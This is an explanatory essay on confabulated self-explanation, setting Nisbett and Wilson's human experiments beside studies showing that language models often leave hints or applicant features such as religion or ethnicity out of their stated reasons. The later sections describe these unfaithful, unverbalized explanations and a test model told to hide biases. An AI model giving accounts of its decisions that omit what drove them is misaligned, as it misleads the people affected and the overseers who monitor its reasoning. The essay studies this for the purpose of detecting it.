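# Confabulated self-explanation in humans and language models

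## What is a confabulated explanation, and how is one caught?

People confabulate when they give a false explanation or memory without intending to deceive or knowing that it is false. The idea began in neurology, with patients who had lost parts of their memory. Psychologists later extended it to healthy people's accounts of their own choices, and some researchers now apply it to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

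In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked passers-by to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. The passers-by strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but when asked why, none of them mentioned its position.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 two loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. The model rejected one and approved the other. It explained both decisions by the same debt-to-income ratio, which it described as a serious problem in the rejected application and as tolerable in the approved one.

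Both are self-explanations, meaning a person's or model's own account of why it judged, chose or answered as it did. Both omit what influenced the answer and give a more respectable reason instead.

### From false memories to false reasons

Between 1887 and 1891, the Russian psychiatrist Sergei Korsakoff described a disorder, linked to alcoholism, in which patients quickly forgot recent events and produced "pseudo-reminiscences" (*Cerebral localization of higher functions*). In 1901, Karl Bonhoeffer distinguished dream-like, spontaneous confabulations from "confabulation of embarrassment", in which the patient fills a gap in memory. *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation* traces later terminology to this distinction. Clinicians now call a confabulation "provoked" when a direct question sets it off. A false answer to "why did you do that?" resembles provoked confabulation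 more than the spontaneous kind.

*Stranger than Fiction* (Bortolotti, 2017) describes Henry, who has frontal brain damage. He correctly reports that he is married with four children, but says he married four months ago, when it was actually thirty years ago. Asked how he could have four children after four months of marriage, he says he adopted them, which is also false. Henry believes what he says, so he is not lying but filling a gap in his memory with the most plausible story he can build from what he still remembers.

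On Bortolotti's account, everyday confabulation follows the same pattern. A shopper or hiring manager does not know what swayed their decision. Because they are unaware of this, they rarely say "I don't know" and instead give a reason that would ordinarily be a good one.

Bortolotti would define a confabulation as a poorly grounded explanation, even if it is true, because someone with no access to the real cause may still guess it correctly. Most cases in the literature are both poorly grounded and false, and falsehood is usually easier to check, so the simpler definition, a false explanation, is good enough for most purposes.

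Unlike a confabulator, a liar knows that the story is untrue. Confabulation also differs from simple error. A customer who misreads a price tag and buys a coat because it looks cheap is wrong about the price but right about why they bought it. Language models also "hallucinate", meaning they produce fluent false statements about the world, such as a reference to a book that does not exist. Some writers call this confabulation too, and it is easy to confuse with confabulated self-explanation.

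A self-explanation is confabulated when it misstates what produced the answer, whether or not its claims about the subject are correct. In an experiment in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026), a model adjusted computer code to make it run faster and stated why each change should help. The changes helped 72% of the time, but the stated mechanism matched the measurements only 41% of the time. The mismatches are mistakes about how a processor behaves, and they don't show whether the model misdescribed itself, because it may well have chosen the changes based on its mistaken theory. When applied to a model, "confabulated" describes the output and implies nothing about sincerity.

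### What a speaker can get wrong

Someone who answers "why did you choose that?" can be wrong about what they chose, what caused the choice, or whether it was justified. Bortolotti imagines three shoppers who each take the rightmost of four identical pairs of stockings and say it was the brightest.

- Sylvia really did believe it was the brightest. Her belief is false, but it is what moved her, so her explanation is correct.
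- Roberto took the pair because of where it lay. He has the cause wrong, and he confabulates.
- Swati also responded to position, but she hears "why" as a request to defend her choice. She offers a reason that would be a good one if the stockings differed, and makes no claim about causes at all.

Their answers are word for word the same, so we can't tell them apart by what they say. Even Sylvia may be partly right, because the position of the stockings may have made them seem brighter to her. She would then have named the immediate cause of her choice without knowing what produced it.

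*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) uses this gap to argue that sceptics about introspection confuse the causes of a decision with the deciding itself, and that only the deciding is a proper target of introspection. This may defend introspection, but it does little to defend the explanation, because a rejected applicant who asks why the manager hired someone with an equal record wants to know the cause.

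People show choice blindness when they are asked to justify an option they did not choose and do not report the mismatch. Two ice-cream cases from the philosophical literature show how this differs from confabulation about causes. In the first, Anna picks chocolate because her sister did, but explains that chocolate is her favourite flavour. She knows what she picked but is wrong about why. In the second, Anna asks for chocolate, but her mother mishears, praises her for choosing vanilla and asks why she chose it. Anna replies that vanilla is the more delicate flavour.

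Here she is defending a choice she never made. She may have forgotten what she said, or she may have changed her mind without noticing, in which case her praise of vanilla may be a true report of what she now prefers. She may also just be humouring her mother. So evidence that people miss a swap does not by itself show that they misjudge the causes of choices they remember correctly. The stockings study, in turn, does not show that anyone forgot which pair they took.

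### How a language model comes to write its reasons

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the function again, until the reply is complete. The picking usually involves some randomness, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. Developers set the function's internal numbers by training it, first to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, and then to favour replies that people or automatic checks rate as good.

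A language model generates an explanation by the same process it uses to generate an answer. It has no separate log of its reasons that it could copy from.

Many current models write out some reasoning, which researchers call the chain of thought, before they answer. This text is part of the input from which the model computes its answer, so it can help produce the answer, as intermediate sums on paper help a person. A reason given after the answer had no part in producing it and can only describe, accurately or not, how the answer was reached.

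Writing the reasons before the answer does not guarantee that they explain it. A model may favour an answer as soon as it has the question, then write reasoning that leads to it. Arcuschin and colleagues point out that even when a model needs its chain of thought to solve a task, the text may omit some of what went into the answer. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Plausible to Actionable* that asking for reasons can itself change the answer, so a model may use a different process when it explains its answer than when it gives the answer alone.

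Herrewijnen and colleagues hold that models have no access to the processes behind their outputs. This doesn't seem to follow from how models are designed. While writing an explanation, a typical model can still use intermediate values it computed when it read the question, so a true report after the fact is possible. But the model doesn't have to use those values in its explanation, and experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

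Researchers judge explanations by their plausibility and faithfulness. A *plausible* explanation sounds convincing to its reader, and a *faithful* one names the factors that produced the answer. An explanation can have either quality without the other, and neither depends on the answer being right. A model can explain faithfully how it reached a wrong answer, or support a right answer with a convincing reason that played no part in producing it. Plausibility is easy to measure because readers can rate it, but *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls measuring faithfulness an open problem. Nobody can observe the decision process directly, so researchers rely on proxies, whose results can vary across tasks and models.

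### The counterfactual test

One such proxy is to change a single factor, hold the rest fixed, and see whether the answer changes and whether the explanation mentions that factor. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. The model chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve, which again killed the men. The stated principle alone could not have produced both answers.

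A single reversal could still be chance, given the randomness in how models answer. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore work with hundreds or thousands of pairs. For each case *x*, such as a loan file, they make one copy *x*⁺ that promotes the factor and another *x*⁻ that removes or diminishes it, and they record the model's decision *M* as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Pairs with matching decisions carry no evidence of influence. The rest fall into two groups:

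- *D*⁺, where *M*(*x*⁺) = 1 and *M*(*x*⁻) = 0, so the factor helped;
- *D*⁻, where *M*(*x*⁺) = 0 and *M*(*x*⁻) = 1, so the factor hurt.

If the factor makes no difference, the two groups should be about equal in size. Among 100 reversals, a split as uneven as 70 to 30 would happen by chance less than once in ten thousand tries. The factor counts as an *unverbalized bias* if the split is too uneven to be likely by chance and the model gives the factor as a reason in at most 30% of the reversed pairs. "Bias" here means a systematic shift in decisions, whether fair or unfair.

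This test works better on models than on people. A researcher can give a model both versions in separate conversations, so that it has no memory of the first when it sees the second. A person remembers the first version, so psychologists often show the versions to different groups and compare the averages.

If the edit changes only the factor being tested, a positive result proves that the factor shifts decisions across the whole set and that the explanations mostly omit it, but not that the factor decided any particular case. Nisbett and Wilson similarly concede that the hidden influence in their own studies may often have been one of several causes, and that a person who named a different cause may have named the more important one.

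It is also hard to change only one factor at a time. A new first name can change a reader's guess about age or class as well as sex, and Arcuschin and colleagues discarded 42% of their candidate factors after checking for such side effects. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that removing a comma can be enough to change a model's answer. Meaningless reversals like this should go both ways over many pairs, so an uneven split is some evidence of a real effect, but a single striking example is almost none.

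A speaker may leave a factor out of an explanation to be brief, because it seems too obvious to state, or to hide it. Nisbett and Wilson allow that some of their shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, which would be concealment, not confabulation. Arcuschin and colleagues leave open whether a model's omission is deliberate, because someone monitoring the stated reasons would miss the factor either way. That is reasonable for monitoring, but their test therefore finds unfaithful explanations without distinguishing confabulation from other kinds.

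The definition above counts a denial as a mention, even though a flat denial is better evidence of a false explanation than silence is. If religion changed a model's decision but the model wrote that religion was "not a factor", the explanation would count as having verbalized religion. An explanation that listed every fact in the file as a reason would also go uncaught, without showing which facts mattered.

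### The observer test

The counterfactual test gives evidence about whether an explanation is true, while the observer test gives evidence about where it came from. Suppose someone says they enjoyed a party because they liked the people there. Nisbett and Wilson doubt that this explanation requires introspection, since anyone who knows why people enjoy parties could have given it. The guest may have used private knowledge only to check quickly that their worst enemies weren't there.

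Under one proposed standard, a report is evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than the guesses of observers who have a general description of the situation and the response. If the observers do equally well, a true report gives no reason to credit the speaker with *privileged access*, meaning information about one's own states or processes that an outside observer does not have. Bortolotti's worry about grounding matters here because a lucky guess passes the counterfactual test.

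Agreement between a speaker and an outside guesser does not prove that the speaker lacks access to the real cause, because both will give the obvious reason when it is the right one. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, objected early on that using such agreement as evidence against access confounds the test. Cases with an unusual cause are informative because someone with real access should identify the cause and a guesser should not. Even a speaker who does better than the guesser may lack access, since people can use what they know of their own histories and habits to make better guesses about themselves without observing any mental process.

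Mayne and colleagues built a version for models. A second model, the predictor, sees a question and the first model's answer, and has to predict the first model's answer to a closely related question. It does this once without the first model's explanation and once with it. If *A* is the share of correct predictions, the score is

(*A*with − *A*without) / (1 − *A*without),

the fraction of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. A rise from 80% to 86% correct, for instance, is 6 points out of a possible 20, a score of 0.3.

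A good score could just mean that any sensible explanation helps. So the researchers replaced each self-explanation with one written by an outside model that had given the same answer. Self-explanations scored slightly higher in all five model families they compared. We would expect this if models had privileged access, although some of the advantage may arise because the model could read its own chain of thought and the outside model could not. The result is also an average, so a model could still regularly leave one factor, such as religion, out of its explanations.

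Randomness in a model's answers limits the score, because no explanation can reliably predict a random choice. For Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, a predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer would have scored 77.8%, while the model's explanations scored 35.6%. Randomness therefore accounts for some of the shortfall from a perfect score, but less than half.

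## Do people know what caused their judgments?

Other psychologists had doubted introspection before 1977, but they drew on research into perception and memory. Someone who recalls their mother's maiden name usually can't say how they did it, because the name just comes to them. Yet the same person will readily explain why they took a job or disliked a dinner guest. Nisbett and Wilson wanted to know where these fluent answers come from, if not from introspection. Their argument runs in four steps:

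1. People often overlook what influenced a judgment and credit things that had no effect.
2. Outsiders who have only read a description of the situation make much the same mistakes.
3. Speakers and outsiders therefore probably draw on the same source, a stock of shared beliefs about what usually causes what.
4. When someone does explain a judgment correctly, it is because the shared belief happened to fit the case.

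### Missed causes and imagined ones

The stockings result came from an experiment in which Nisbett and Wilson tried and failed to manipulate how the garments smelled, but noticed that people chose by position. In Wilson and Nisbett's fuller 1978 report, the four pairs drew 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% of the choices, from left to right. When the interviewers asked directly whether position could have mattered, virtually everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance, as if they had misheard the question or thought the interviewer was mad.

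Only 52 people took part, so 40% is about 21 people, compared with 13 in an even split. A split this uneven would happen by chance once or twice in a hundred tries. In a companion survey, 378 people chose among four different nightgowns and again favoured the one on the right. But later researchers have not found a general preference for the right. *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* lists several experiments in which people preferred the middle of a row, and according to *Subtly encouraging more deliberate decisions*, people favour the ends in some studies and avoid them in others. The argument against self-knowledge can hold without a universal position effect, but one small survey is not enough to support it.

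In a more controlled experiment, Nisbett and Wilson had 81 students memorise word pairs and then give the first answer that came to mind to prompts such as "name a detergent". Eight of the pairs were chosen to prompt particular answers. For instance, "ocean–moon" was meant to prompt the detergent Tide. On average, the pairs doubled the frequency of these answers, from 10% to 20%. The students could recall nearly all the pairs, but almost never gave one as a reason for their answer. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it, or that they liked the box.

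The doubling also means that about half of the students who gave one of these answers would have given it anyway, so their explanations may have been right. To allow for this, Nisbett and Wilson asked students directly whether the pairs had influenced them. For each answer, they divided the number of students who said yes by the number whom the pair had probably influenced. If students had reported accurately, this ratio would have been near 100%. It ranged from 0 to 244%, so for some answers no one reported the influence, and for others many more students reported it than had probably been influenced.

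People also credit things that had no effect on their judgments. In another experiment, 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some copies left out a description of the baby's messy crib. Omitting it changed the average rating of the scene's emotional impact by less than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale, yet 86% of the students who had read the description said it had increased the impact. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that some of these students may have been saying what they thought the experimenters wanted to hear.

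Some people even get cause and effect backwards. For *The Halo Effect*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) filmed the same college teacher giving a warm interview and a cold one. Students who saw the cold interview found his looks, mannerisms and accent irritating, and said these had made them like him less. Students who saw the warm interview found the same features appealing, which shows that his coldness had made the first group dislike those features.

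Nisbett and Wilson chose their situations largely because they expected people to be wrong about what caused their judgments. That is a sound way to show that such errors happen, but not to measure how common they are. Morris and colleagues took up that question in 2025. Nisbett and Wilson's own predictions were no better than their subjects' reports. Most of the factors the two researchers expected to matter had no effect, and many that they expected to be irrelevant did have an effect.

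### Observers who guess the same

Showing that people are wrong about what caused their judgments doesn't explain how they arrive at their answers. In *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson (2006) credits Nisbett and Wilson with taking on this harder question when most researchers would have stopped at the criticism. Nisbett and Wilson used the observer test to answer it.

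Nisbett and Nancy Bellows ran the main experiment. Women read a long file on an applicant for a job as a crisis counsellor. The experimenters varied five things independently: whether the file described her as attractive, whether it listed superb academic credentials, whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, whether she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities and said how much each factor had influenced each rating. Observers, who never saw the file, answered general questions, such as how knowing that someone was attractive would affect how much they liked her.

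The table gives the correlations, where 1 means that two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated.

| Rating | Readers' reports and observers' guesses | Readers' reports and actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

Readers were accurate about intelligence, but so were the observers, whose guesses correlated 0.98 with the actual effects. It is common knowledge that good grades make a person seem clever. Readers and observers were about equally wrong about the other three ratings. Few people suspect, for example, that they rate someone more kindly because they are about to meet her. By the observer test, even the readers' accurate reports about intelligence are not evidence of privileged access.

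These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because each is based on only five pairs of averages, one for each factor. With so few pairs, even 0.84 misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The averages also hide differences between readers. Some readers may have known that the applicant's looks had swayed them, and others that they had not, while the average of their reports still equalled the average of the observers' guesses. The readers' average reports about liking were wrong, but the experiment could not show whether some readers knew more than an observer.

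Shared errors are better evidence than shared correct answers that speakers and observers draw on a common source. In the *Rabbit, Run* experiment, students misreported how certain passages had affected them, and students who had not read those passages predicted almost exactly the same effects. In the word-pair experiment, students and observers tended to judge the same pairs influential, and both groups' estimates correlated slightly negatively with the true effects.

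### Knowing what you feel without knowing why

Nisbett and Wilson doubted only people's knowledge of causes and mental processes. They accepted that people know their own history, what they are attending to and what they are sensing, and know their emotions, evaluations and plans better than any observer does. On this view, a shopper can be sure of preferring one pair of stockings and still be wrong about what produced the preference.

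Some later writers don't limit their claims to causes. Chater argues in *Introspection is an illusion created by the brain* that we have no stable beliefs or desires to report, and that the mind makes them up when someone asks. The stockings, word-pair and job-applicant experiments don't support such a broad claim, because they tested only what people said about causes.

The boundary between mental content and process is not sharp, though, because people can also misreport content such as their own earlier opinions. In an experiment by Goethals and Reckman that Nisbett and Wilson cite, high-school students supported busing children between schools to achieve racial integration until a persuasive student talked most of them out of it. They then recalled having opposed busing all along, even though the experimenters had warned that they would check the original answers.

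The sceptics' claim also depends on what counts as a process. An acquaintance told the two psychologists that he had retrieved his mother's maiden name by thinking of his uncle's surname, which was the same. They replied that this was only an intermediate result, and that he still couldn't say how he had got from one to the other. That is true, but his answer would satisfy most people who ask "how did you work that out?" If intermediate results count as content rather than process, the sceptics have conceded that people can report much of what an ordinary explanation contains.

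### Asking sooner

In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), Ericsson and Simon build their reply on this concession. They point out that everything Nisbett and Wilson class as knowable is information a person holds in short-term memory while thinking. People can report it reliably while they still have it in mind, but other thoughts can push it out within seconds, and people who no longer remember it have to infer it. So the best reports come from people who think aloud during a task, and the worst from people who answer general questions afterwards.

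Nisbett and Wilson interpret a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier differently from Ericsson and Simon. Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling too far apart to reach at once. When they were stuck, he casually set one cord swinging. They typically solved the problem within 45 seconds by tying a weight to one cord and swinging it like a pendulum. Fewer than a third credited the hint, even after persistent questioning. Some people had also seen a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, and all of them credited that one instead. Nisbett and Wilson take this as evidence that even the people who named the right hint were guessing. But according to Ericsson and Simon, the people who didn't mention the hint described the solution as arriving in a single step, while everyone who described several steps mentioned it. This fits the idea that people may not store a thought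 in memory when it immediately triggers the next one.

They also cite evidence that speaking during a task captures more. People who solved puzzles aloud sometimes announced a sudden insight, but the record of what they had said showed the idea developing gradually. In a card-sorting experiment, people put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. This mostly shows that people know what they are about to do when they follow a rule they can put into words. It is little evidence about whether they know why a face or a fabric appeals to them.

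Ericsson and Simon accept that thinking aloud has limits. Recognition and well-practised skills leave only their results in short-term memory. If a pair of stockings seemed finer because of its position, a shopper thinking aloud would say "this one looks finer" without mentioning position. Having to give reasons can also alter the judgment. In one study, clinical psychologists who had to explain their assessments took two or three times as long and seem to have weighed the evidence differently.

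Ericsson and Simon raise another objection, which applies to most of the 1977 experiments no matter how soon the experimenters asked their questions. A student who read only one version of the drowning scene has no memory of reacting to the other, so they can only guess whether the passage increased the impact. This explains the errors, but they still matter, because someone who asks whether they were turned down for a job because of their accent is asking for the same kind of comparison.

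### Was position really the cause?

Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, argue that the shoppers may not have been wrong. The shoppers inspected the row one pair at a time from left to right, as people usually do. Suppose a shopper compares each pair with the one before and prefers the new pair unless it is worse. Since the pairs are identical, she ends up with the last one. Her immediate reason is a judgment about quality, as she says, and position only determines the order in which she looks. Newell and Shanks, who trace the argument to Smith and Miller (1978), compare her to someone who views apartments from Monday to Thursday and takes the last. We wouldn't say the day of the week had unconsciously influenced that choice.

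This is plausible, but nobody asked the shoppers whether they had compared the pairs this way. The rule also can't fully explain their choices, because anyone who followed it strictly would take the last pair, and 60% took a different one. And since the rule only requires the last pair to be no worse than the others, "it's the best quality" doesn't explain why a shopper took that pair when all four were equal.

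By this argument, the shoppers who denied that position had affected them may well have been right, if they meant that position was not among their reasons. But at least some of them were wrong if they meant that they would have chosen the same pair in any position.

This defence is harder to make for the students in the word-pair experiment. They could truthfully have said that Tide just came to mind, but they gave reasons why it did, such as "my mother uses it". Where the memorised pair had prompted the word, that explanation was at best incomplete.

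### Which of the 1977 conclusions survive?

People can fail to recognize that something influenced their judgment even when they remember the thing itself clearly. The word-pair and halo experiments support this even without the stocking experiment. Newell and Shanks found little convincing evidence of unconscious influences in the areas of decision research they reviewed. Sher and Winkielman (2014) reply that Newell and Shanks understate the evidence. McLaren, Dunn and colleagues (2014) agree that nobody has established an "intelligent cognitive unconscious", but warn against concluding that there are no unconscious influences.

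The theory that people explain their judgments using shared beliefs also holds up for cases where they have no memory of the cause. Ericsson and Simon agree that people infer the cause in those cases, and it would be odd for observers to make the same mistakes as speakers if the speakers were drawing on private information.

The evidence contradicts the claim that correct explanations, too, come only from shared beliefs that happen to fit. Newell and Shanks cite three later studies in which people did better than observers at identifying what drove their own responses. They also describe an experiment in which people learned to predict an outcome from several cues and, after each prediction, rated how much they had relied on each cue. These ratings correlated strongly with the weights the researchers calculated from the predictions.

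Older studies had suggested that professionals were much less accurate about their own judgments. When 13 stockbrokers said how much weight they gave to various indicators, their answers correlated only 0.34 with the weights implied by their choices. Nisbett and Wilson doubted that even this modest accuracy came from introspection, since brokers learn in training what they are supposed to weigh. They suggested checking whether a broker's report of his own weights predicts his choices any better than his report of another broker's weights does.

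Newell and Shanks describe a later test by Harries and colleagues that comes close to this. General practitioners made prescribing decisions about 130 hypothetical patients, each described by 13 facts such as age and cholesterol level. Ten months later, each doctor looked at 12 bar charts. One showed how heavily the doctor's own decisions had depended on each fact, and the others showed the same for 11 colleagues. Each doctor picked the three charts they thought were closest to their own way of deciding. Their own chart was among the three 48% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. This may reflect familiarity with their own habits rather than introspection, but the doctors could not have identified their own charts from beliefs that all doctors share.

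## Do language models mention what biased their answers?

In one of the first tests of this question, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) put a few worked examples before each multiple-choice question and ordered the options so that the correct answer in the examples was always (A). GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, early models from OpenAI and Anthropic, then often chose (A) for the new question too. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, a review by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), reports that the models' step-by-step reasoning never mentioned the ordering and instead argued for whichever option they had picked. Position also swayed Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, who didn't mention it among their reasons. Turpin and colleagues also tried other biases, such as adding the user's own guess, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%.

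### Hints in the question

Developers have since built *reasoning models*, which learn by trial and error to write a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. They asked exam-style questions with and without a hint, such as an expert's opinion or a leaked answer key, that pointed to a particular answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time and R1 about 39%. Chains that left out the hint tended to be longer than chains that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

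These rates are low, but older models did worse. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) used a Stanford professor's opinion as the hint. DeepSeek-R1 described the hint's influence in 59% of the cases where it switched answers, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which shares its base model but lacks the reasoning training. When a user instead objected to the first answer and asked if the model was sure, even the reasoning models almost never gave the objection as their reason for changing the answer.

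Chua and Evans suspect that the way developers train ordinary chat models is partly to blame. Developers often use a second model, built to imitate human preferences, to score the whole reply, including the reasoning. A reply that wavers and then defers to a professor may score lower than one that argues confidently for the same answer. When Chua and Evans had OpenAI's GPT-4o score such replies, it gave higher scores to those that left out the hint. This evidence is indirect, because they had no access to the scoring models that developers use.

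For *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave the same six kinds of hint to 12 reasoning models, some released in the winter of 2025–26, from nine developers. A hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and were only weakly related to model size.

This doesn't show that models became much more candid within a year, because DeepSeek-R1 was in both experiments and its rate rose from 39% to 74.8%. Young suggests that its rate rose because the new hints were more explicit, the judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements, and DeepSeek may have updated the model in the meantime.

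When a model switches to a hinted answer without mentioning the hint, the hint may not have caused the switch. Chua and Evans found that models switch answers 1–5% of the time because of randomness or a trivial change in wording. In Young's study, the hint that models acknowledged least often was a statement that the model had chosen a certain answer in an earlier conversation. Models saw this hint before 5,976 questions and switched to the hinted answer 650 times, acknowledging the hint in 35.5% of those cases. If they would have switched to that answer without the hint in just 2% of trials, then about 120 of the 650 switches involved no influence to acknowledge.

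Many users see only the final answer, which mentions the hint much less often than the chain of thought does. In a rough keyword search, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the chains but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young describes this as suppression, but a final answer is a short summary that omits most of the reasoning, and a keyword search can't show whether the hint was concealed or just left out for brevity.

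### Influences that nobody planted

Planted hints are conspicuous and rare in real decisions. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) studied hiring instead. They found that cues to an applicant's race or gender shifted models' decisions by 6–12%, and that the shift was smaller when the model reasoned before deciding. They had to choose which factors to test, so they could only find biases they already had in mind.

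Arcuschin and colleagues automated the search. Their procedure for finding unverbalized biases works as follows.

1. A language model reads 30 sample files and lists features that might sway a biased human judge. It does not see the tested model's decisions.
2. A second model writes two versions of each file, one with the feature and one without it or with its opposite. A third model checks a sample and throws out features that the second model could not vary cleanly. For instance, the longer résumés also contained more achievements, so résumé length had to go.
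3. The tested model judges the original files. If it already cites a feature in more than 30% of its replies, the feature can't be a hidden influence, and the procedure drops it.
4. The tested model judges both versions of about 200 files, and then of progressively larger batches. Along the way, the procedure drops features that the model cites in more than 30% of flipped decisions, and features that have almost no chance of showing a significant effect.
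5. A remaining feature counts as an unverbalized bias if the flips are lopsided enough. Testing dozens of features gives chance dozens of opportunities to produce a false alarm, so the procedure divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of features.

To test the procedure, the researchers instructed Google's Gemma 3 27B to favour certain loan applicants. The procedure caught 34 of the 40 biases the model was told to hide, and correctly set aside all 40 it was told to state openly.

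They then tested seven models on 1,336 job applications, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. The models were Gemma 3 in two sizes, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. They found 52 unverbalized biases, although many are variants of one another, such as gender bias tested by changing an applicant's first name or by changing a pronoun. The effects averaged 3.4 percentage points and ranged from 1.5 to 6.0. The table gives examples.

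| Favoured feature | Task | Model | Rise in acceptances (points) | Cited in flipped decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority ethnicity | Loans | Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.0 | 1.7% |
| Formal tone | Loans | Gemma 3 27B | 4.4 | 2.4% |
| Female applicant | University | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.3 | 10.9% |
| Fluent Spanish | Hiring | QwQ-32B | 4.0 | 11.8% |
| Minority religion | Loans | Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.7 | 12.4% |
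| Flawless English | Loans | Gemma 3 12B | 3.5 | 1.0% |

Every gender bias favoured women, and every racial or ethnic bias favoured the minority group. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that training against discrimination may have overshot, but they have no direct evidence for this.

In one flipped case, a janitor applying for a loan reported an income of $156,564. When the file described him as Caucasian, Claude Sonnet 4 rejected him, calling the income implausible for his job and raising the possibility of fraud. When the file described him as African American, the model approved the loan and called the same figure "a strong income level". Neither explanation gave ethnicity as a reason.

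### Working through the loan case

Across 2,500 pairs of loan applications that differed in the applicant's religion, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often.

Suppose, for illustration, that 226 pairs flipped in favour of the minority religion and 133 flipped against it. The difference in approvals is then (226 − 133) / 2,500, or 3.7 points. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no decisions, ignores the other 2,141 pairs, where the decision stayed the same. If *b* and *c* are the numbers of flips in each direction, the test computes

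χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = 93² / 359 ≈ 24.

If religion made no difference, χ² would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time and reach 24 about once in a million tries. Arcuschin and colleagues report a similar probability, which is far below the threshold they set to account for testing many features.

These counts also help to interpret the 12.4% citation rate. Religion presumably didn't cause all 359 flips. The model's answers vary from run to run, so chance could account for the 133 flips against the trend and about as many in the other direction. That leaves a net effect of 93 flips, or 26% of the total. On these counts, a perfectly candid model that cited religion only when religion had changed the outcome would cite it in roughly 26% of flipped pairs, and so could fail the test by falling below the 30% threshold.

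The observed 12.4% is still only about half the rate we would expect from a candid model, and religion may have influenced other decisions too. But the ethnicity result is much stronger evidence. Its published effect size and significance level imply that about 120 pairs flipped in favour of the minority applicant and about 30 against. By the same reasoning, ethnicity accounts for more than half of those flips, but the model cited it in 1.7% of them.

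### What the models did cite

Excluding Grok, the search found unverbalized biases in 49 of 1,926 combinations of model, task and feature. In 83% of the others, the model cited the feature too often for it to qualify, and in the remaining 17%, the feature had no significant effect.

The 83% overstates how well the models' explanations disclosed what influenced their decisions. More than half of it comes from the preliminary check on unaltered files, which dropped features without testing whether they affected decisions. A feature could also count as cited even if it was missing from two-thirds of the model's explanations. A follow-up on loans gives a better measure. In it, 99 features significantly shifted QwQ-32B's decisions, and the model's explanations mentioned 96 of them often enough to count as cited.

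Models also tended to mention the largest influences. In one test, moving a job applicant's address to the employer's city raised acceptances by 20 points, and the model consistently discussed location in its explanations. In another, better English raised acceptances by 21.5 points, and the model cited it in 79% of its replies. The largest hidden bias was 6 points. Someone reading these explanations would often have correctly identified what mattered most.

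This does not show that the models have privileged access to their own decisions. Anyone could guess that an employer prefers local applicants with good English, just as Nisbett and Wilson's observers could guess that good grades make a person seem clever. Models were worst at mentioning influences that people would not expect a loan officer to have, or that a loan officer would not want to admit.

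Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned such influences more than the other models did. For one feature related to race, it discussed the applicant's background in 67.5% of its replies to unaltered university applications, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. It sometimes treated minority status as a point in the applicant's favour. In loan decisions, it sometimes said an applicant's background was irrelevant, which also counts as a mention. Grok had only 3 of the 30 hidden biases found in other models. Of the other 27, only 10 were missing because Grok discussed the influence openly. The remaining 17 had no significant effect on its decisions.

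### Are the hidden effects too small to matter?

An effect of 3.7 percentage points changes the outcome for about 37 applicants in every thousand, which is a lot of people at a bank that processes many thousands of loans. The models' hidden biases are about as large as the human bias in Bertrand and Mullainathan's 2004 experiment, though they run in the opposite direction. Employers in that experiment called back about 9.7% of résumés with White-sounding names and 6.5% of those with Black-sounding names, a difference of about three points. Arcuschin and colleagues cite the experiment when they describe their effects as smaller than those in studies of human bias, but the 50% gap in callbacks that it found is relative.

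Small effects limit what anyone can conclude about a particular explanation. If religion changes the outcome for only a few applicants in a hundred, then it did not decide the outcome in most cases where the explanation leaves it out.

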